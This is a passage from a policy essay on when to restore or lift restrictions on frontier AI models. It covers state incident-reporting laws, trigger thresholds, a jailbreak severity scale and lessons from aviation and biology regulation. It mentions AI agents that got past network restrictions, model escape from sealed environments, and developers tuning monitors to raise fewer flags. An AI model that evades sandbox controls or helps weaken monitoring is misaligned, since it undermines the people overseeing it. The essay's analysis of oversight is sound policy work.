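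If the September escape had qualified, California's deadline, counted from 20 September, would have been 5 October, four days after OpenAI resumed training. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 September, early enough for officials to ask questions before training resumed. Early reports will contain less detail, but all three laws let developers amend them later.

Even a prompt report might not reach anyone who could act on it. State officials may pass reports to the federal government but don't have to, and none of the three laws lets them suspend a model because of an incident. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

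Auditors in Illinois will instead check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and assess its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California and New York have no equivalent to these audits. The auditors will see unredacted documents. They may have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on their findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

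Yearly audits are far too infrequent to trigger a withdrawal, and a developer could pass one while following a weak framework. But auditors could find faults in the reporting system, such as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring that could have hidden hundreds of actions.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger restores a restriction as soon as a stated event occurs. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is nearly automatic, since staff must pause an activity unless they can show within that time that a serious alert is false. With a discretionary trigger, officials review the facts and decide whether to restore the restriction. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, for example, reserved the right to restore the licence requirement for Anthropic's models.

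Automatic triggers can restore restrictions quickly because nobody has to call a meeting. Developers also have more reason to expect enforcement, since lobbying is useless when officials have no choice to make. But a simple count can rise by chance. Suppose an acceptably safe model produces an average of ten severe flags a month, at random. If a regulator withdraws the model automatically after 20 flags in one month rather than 16, it is less likely to withdraw a safe model by mistake, but may respond more slowly if the model becomes unsafe.

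| Flags in a month that trigger withdrawal | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a doubled rate in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 84% |
| 20 | 4% | 53% |

The lower threshold would probably cause a needless withdrawal every couple of years. The higher one would miss almost half of all doublings in their first month. No threshold avoids both problems, although a longer record or a second indicator would help.

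Developers can game an automatic trigger for restoring restrictions by adjusting their monitors to raise fewer severe flags. Outsiders could abuse one too, for example by saving up jailbreaks and publishing them when a rival is about to release a model. Officials with discretion can take such tricks into account, but they can also give in to pressure or wait too long for certainty.

A regulator could combine the two by making the first response automatic, mild and short. Sixteen flags might trigger a one-week freeze on any expansion while officials investigate. They would then have to restore the restriction or publish their reasons for lifting the freeze. Full automatic withdrawal suits events that are serious and easy to recognise, such as a model escaping from a sealed environment. Jailbreaks need more judgement because people often find minor ones.

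### Scoring a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The severity scale it is drafting with other companies has four criteria, and the first two describe what an attacker gains:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct harmful tasks for which the same method works.
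- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily other people can obtain the method.

The two findings described here are invented. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 4 (high), are also invented, because the proposal did not include a points system. In finding A, people share a short prompt online that makes a public model point out simple programming errors, which older models can also find. In finding B, after days of work, a government tester gets the same model to plan several kinds of attack on power stations that would normally require a team of experts.

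| Criterion | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Findings A and B have equal totals but need different responses. The developer can patch A in its next update, because even widespread use of it would do little harm. B could be disastrous, so the decision depends on whether the developer can repair the model before attackers work out the method. Officials should suspend public access if the repair would take three weeks and attackers might need only two, but a patch might be enough if the developer could finish it in two days.

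A regulator should therefore not simply add up the scores. It could first ask whether capability gain and breadth are high enough for serious harm, and then use the other two criteria to estimate how much time remains. It would also need to estimate how long a repair would take, which the scale leaves out. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids. It has not said what score would lead it to withdraw a model.

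When a jailbreak's capability gain is measured against other AI models, its score falls as those models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with it. Several developers with equally dangerous jailbreaks could each point to the others' models and call their own jailbreak minor. Measuring the gain against what people can do without any frontier model would avoid this.

The developer also shouldn't be the only one to score a finding. In June, Anthropic thought the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor and the government did not. If both had scored it on a shared scale, they would at least have known which criterion they disagreed about.

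### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has lifted one aviation restriction, imposed another after a new failure, and then eased the second in steps. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes that killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. A faulty automatic flight-control system had contributed to both crashes.

The FAA ended the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, but most of the aircraft could not fly that day. On the same date, it issued a report on minimum pilot training and a directive on correcting the unsafe condition, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) required airlines to make the corrections, train pilots and carry out maintenance before flying existing aircraft again. Flying magazine reports that the corrections included new software. The FAA also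 had to approve each US airline's training programme and individually certify every aircraft built during the grounding, according to IndustryWeek's *FAA Recertifies Boeing 737 Max for Flight* (2020). China kept the 737 MAX grounded until 2023.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January, after reviewing data from 40 inspections, the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and repair process that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service. The agency also refused to let Boeing expand production until the company had resolved its quality problems. This restriction became a limit of 38 aircraft a month.

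The FAA approved a way to return the aircraft to service in less than three weeks but held production at that level for 21 months. An AI regulator could likewise let a repaired model return to use quickly while continuing to limit how fast its developer expands.

The conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service in 2020 mainly concerned software and pilot training, but the door plug later failed because of faulty assembly. The FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, and its checks of individual aircraft did not prevent the failure. It would also be a mistake to monitor AI only for the hazard that caused the first emergency.

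To raise the production ceiling, Boeing had to show that its factories had improved. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reports that an audit found problems with process control and parts handling, that Boeing had 90 days to write a corrective plan, and that weekly meetings reviewed its performance. AirInsight reports that production increases depended on six quality indicators, checked monthly. These include hours spent redoing work and parts shortages, which can reveal trouble long before an accident.

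| Date | Aircraft a month | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | The door-plug failure |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspections of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | Good results on the indicators, a trial at the higher rate and a final FAA review |
| 2027 | 52 | Boeing's target |

Accounts differ on whether the FAA lifted the formal ceiling in October 2025 or only raised it. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA lifted it, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 a month in May 2026. Either way, Boeing went through another FAA review before it sped up. The figures are permitted rates, and actual output did not always match them. In September 2026, slow wing production was still keeping Boeing from a steady 47 a month,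 according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

In September 2025, as Boeing's indicators improved, the FAA (2025) also let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, on alternating weeks. This freed FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

It is hard to tell how much the ceiling itself improved quality, because production was well below 38 a month for much of 2024, when Boeing also had a strike (Yamat and Funk, 2025). The extra inspections may have mattered more.

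### An output ceiling for AI

For AI, a regulator could limit the number of agents that a developer may run at once on its newest model. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10,000, with these invented indicators:

| Indicator | Needed for an increase | Triggers a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flags per 100,000 tasks | Below 50 | Above 150 |
| Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Above 99.9% | Below 99% |
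| Serious alerts that staff investigate within an hour | Above 95% | Below 80% |
| Expert hours needed to break the safeguards | Above 100 | Below 20 |

If all four indicators met the standard for three months and the developer passed a review, the ceiling would rise by a quarter. Three increases would take at least nine months and bring it to about 19,500. If any indicator reached the last column, the ceiling would automatically return to its previous level. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 63 severe flags per 100,000, which would leave the ceiling unchanged.

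The comparison with aircraft has limits. Inspectors can count the 737 MAX aircraft built to an approved design and check each one for loose bolts. Copies of an AI model all share the same flaws, so checking more than one reveals nothing new. But the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions and tools, so inspectors have to examine how people use it. Developers also change their models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft's design.

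A ceiling on the number of agents would also work differently from Boeing's production ceiling. Slower production gives Boeing's mechanics more time to build each aircraft properly. Running fewer agents does not make any of them safer, though it leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong and helps staff keep up with alerts. That is useful against frequent, moderate harm, but a single agent could still steal a model's weights. A limit on how often a developer may start a large training run or release a new model would be closer to Boeing's ceiling, because haste can make that work less careful.

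### Signs that a phase has moved too fast

An early warning sign is a growing backlog of uninvestigated alerts. Suppose a developer receives 500 alerts a week and can investigate 600. If use and alerts grow by 5% a week, staff will fall behind after four weeks, perhaps long before any harm occurs. Regulators should also worry if a developer starts exempting some work from monitoring to keep up.

Repeated failures of the same kind suggest that a repair was too narrow. For example, OpenAI's agents got past its network restrictions in July and again in September. Another bad sign is when victims or outside researchers keep finding incidents before the developer does, because this means the developer's monitors are missing them.

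A phase may be too short to produce evidence. OpenAI's September failure came 23 days after the restart, so a regulator that required only two weeks without a failure would already have approved the next step. Phases need to be longer to detect rare failures and to test safeguards that attackers have only begun to study.

A fall in the number of reports may mean that the model has become safer, or that employees have stopped reporting problems because they fear another halt. A regulator could check whether employees still report problems by staging a harmless incident inside the developer's systems, telling only a few senior staff, and timing how long the report takes to arrive.

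## Ending temporary rules or making them permanent

When a regulator has lifted a halt, raised the caps and approved the last waiting model, some transitional rules will still be in force, such as licences for large training runs, weekly reports and a power to withdraw models. Someone must decide whether each rule lapses, continues for another term or becomes ordinary regulation. The AI restrictions of 2026 are too recent to show how such decisions turn out, so the evidence comes from emergency laws and from two fields of biology in which hazardous research stopped and later resumed under new rules.

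### Sunset clauses, reviews and open-ended rules

| Type of rule | If nobody acts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date | A useful rule lapses, or legislators renew it out of habit |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Officials hold the review and change nothing |
| Open-ended rule | The rule continues | Nobody ever asks whether it is still needed |

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule, and they often keep it. When 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

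Governments can also get around an expiry date. The US export control statute lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A sunset clause on AI licences would therefore achieve little if officials could impose the same limits under another power.

A law can expire even when hardly anyone wants it to. The authority for a US programme of research grants to small businesses ran out on 1 October 2025. Congress renewed it in April 2026, but companies spent about nine months without a way to apply, and awards will stretch well into 2027, according to Duane Morris' *Recap* (2026). If a licensing law lapsed in the same way, developers might lose the only legal route to approval, or dangerous training might briefly need no approval. A short, one-time automatic extension would give legislators time to finish without letting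 them postpone the decision indefinitely.

### Do emergency powers shrink back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during crises and usually shrink only part of the way back, a pattern called the ratchet effect. In his account, a war or depression creates demand for government action, and officials gain money and authority, much of which they later give up. But the government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, because agencies and the companies that benefit from the new rules defend them, courts have approved them, and the public has grown used to them.

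US federal spending fits the argument loosely. It rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell nearly to its 1940 level, at about 11%, by 1948. Its later growth had other causes too, including the Cold War and an ageing population. The end of wartime price controls and of most Covid-19 restrictions also counts against a strong version of the argument.

Higgs's ratchet argument is stronger for legal authority than for spending. President Roosevelt closed the country's banks in 1933 under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 for use against wartime enemies. Limits on American investment in Chinese AI have followed a similar path. They began with an executive order in August 2023, and Congress wrote them into statute in December 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026). The statute lets the Treasury add new sectors without further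 legislation, and in October 2026 it proposed adding biotechnology. These limits are an example of the ratchet, but an elected legislature approved the permanent version, which is better than an emergency order that nobody revisits.

The opposite worry is that governments drop controls once people stop paying attention. In 2018 Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from the strictest rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also found that lighter regulation had weakened its own supervision.

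A temporary rule can become permanent in law but end in practice if officials stop using the power it grants. An AI regulator should therefore record how often it uses each power as well as when the power expires.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 2026

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli* after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

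In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

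The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this into binding guidelines for its grant recipients in June 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), with three levels of biological containment for host bacteria. At the second biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned the most worrying experiments outright.

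Several kinds of evidence then persuaded NIH to relax the rules:

- Volunteers swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days.
- Infectious-disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.
- Biologists discovered the same year that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium.
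- NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. Bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether the mice ate them or received them by injection. Some other constructs did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself.

Critics replied that the mouse experiment tested only one virus and one bacterial strain. NIH did relax its rules most for K-12, where the evidence was best. In 1976, a biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed a P4 laboratory, or a P3 laboratory with an especially well-tested crippled strain. After revisions in 1979 and 1980, a P1 laboratory and ordinary K-12 were enough. In 1982, NIH replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for special review.

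An NIH advisory committee recommended these changes and the agency's director decided on them, so NIH was judging the safety of research that it funded. At first the committee consisted almost entirely of scientists, but the government later added people from law, ethics and public health.

The rules became much lighter but never ended. In 1981 two scientists proposed making them voluntary, and NIH refused. The agency did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would no longer send yearly updates on their safety committees, but would need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). NIH was still considering the draft in November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*,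 a list of regulatory changes.

### Dangerous pathogen research, 2012 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in 2012 two groups made headlines by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, flu researchers stopped such work for a year. In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and a dangerous flu virus.

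In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no expiry date and would last until officials adopted a new policy, which they hoped to do in less than a year (U.S. Government, 2014). Agencies could exempt urgent work. The process took 38 months and included a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017.

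Funding decisions now depended on eight criteria, which a government committee applied case by case. One required that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, pointed out that a researcher could always meet this criterion by asking a narrow enough question. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, would have preferred to see the new system working before the pause ended.

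The HHS policy on gain-of-function research hardly worked. By January 2023 the committee had reviewed only three proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended defining when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen.

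Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the review of one team's proposal to study mutations in a weakened Covid-19 virus. The team applied for funding in February 2022 and had no template for the documents the review committee wanted. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so much time.

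A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect a year later. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but criticised its secrecy. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 set the policy aside and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A new review body must examine borderline projects, normally within 90 days. The policy has no expiry date, but the government must review it at least every four years.

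The suspension continues until agencies have published guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance, which fell on 17 November, but elsewhere allows 180 days. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused. According to Huxiu's Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects stopped in 2025 concern tuberculosis.

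Twelve years after the first pause, the government is still working out what the policy should cover, and scientists still cannot tell what it forbids. Lipsitch, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the response to outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria.

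### Why one set of rules loosened and the other did not

The simplest explanation is that recombinant DNA in the K-12 strain of *E. coli* proved much safer than people had feared, and biologists could show this with inexpensive experiments. Nobody can ethically test whether an enhanced flu virus would spread among people. Lipsitch and a colleague instead estimated the danger from records of laboratory infections, but prominent virologists disputed their interpretation. Even years without an escape would prove little. Undark cites an estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. If all twelve went ten years without an escape, the rate could still be 2.5% per laboratory per year (3 ÷ 120), or about one escape every three years across the twelve.

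Only some AI hazards can be studied without first creating the danger. Testers can repeatedly attack the safeguards of a hosted model, much as biologists tested the E. coli strain K-12. But developers can't be certain what a much stronger model will do until they train it, just as answering some questions about viruses requires making the dangerous virus. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about K-12. The bacterium stayed much the same for years, so each result added to the last, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of a kind that its predecessor had passed.

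Cooperation among researchers explains more of the difference between the recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogen cases than the size of the field does, since pathogen research is the smaller field. The recombinant DNA researchers called for their own moratorium, although James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter proposing it, soon turned against the restrictions. Virologists split in 2014 into two camps, each with hundreds of signatures. Few companies can afford the largest AI training runs, which makes that work easier to oversee, but they compete much harder than the biologists did.

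Both groups of biologists also depended on federal grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. It could not do this with private companies, and according to the 2026 pathogen policy, stopping all privately funded work would take legislation. Frontier AI developers do not depend on government grants, so a regulator would need statutory powers from the start.

**Commercial pressure.** Herbert Boyer, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the prospect of new drugs gave universities and companies a reason to want lighter rules on recombinant DNA research. But NIH had evidence for its main relaxations and made them before the first such drug, human insulin, won approval in 1982, so commercial pressure probably sped up the loosening without being its main cause. Dangerous pathogen research promises few products, so it has no comparable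 industry behind it. For AI, the pressure is far stronger than it was for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and regulators should expect calls to relax the rules whether or not the evidence supports doing so.

Public trust was low in the 1970s too. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. A board of residents studied the subject for months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Pathogen reviewers, by contrast, were anonymous, and a GAO report found that the health department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. The suspicion that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory then turned oversight into a partisan dispute, although many virologists consider a natural origin more likely. Openness might not have prevented that dispute, and if a serious recombinant DNA accident had happened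 in 1977, it might have ended the loosening of those rules just as abruptly. The secret US framework for testing AI models resembles the pathogen reviews more than the Cambridge board.

NIH's rules had several containment levels, so the agency could move a whole class of experiments down a level when new evidence arrived. The pathogen committee decided single cases in private, so other researchers learned almost nothing from its three decisions in five years. AI regulators can choose NIH's design, for example by publishing security levels for training and stating what evidence would move a type of model from one level to the next.

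### Which AI rules should last

Duties to report incidents and compute use are good candidates for permanent law because they place a relatively small burden on developers and provide the evidence for every other decision. California, New York and Illinois have already put reporting duties into ordinary statutes.

Licences and output ceilings restrict much more, so they should expire after perhaps three years unless the legislature renews them. Finke's objection that a fixed time limit can end before the danger has passed applies here too. A regulator could partly address this by publishing its evidence six months before the vote, including how many applications it refused, its test results and which incidents the rule would have prevented. If it had refused no applications in three years, legislators would need to find out whether developers had become safer or reviewers had stopped checking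 applications properly.

It is harder to decide whether the power to restore a restriction should expire. Higgs's argument favors letting it lapse, since officials may find new uses for a power they still have. But a government that gave it up might have to improvise in the next emergency, as the United States did with export law in June 2026. Congress could make the power permanent but limit how long each order lasts, as in the Atlantic Council's 30-day proposal.
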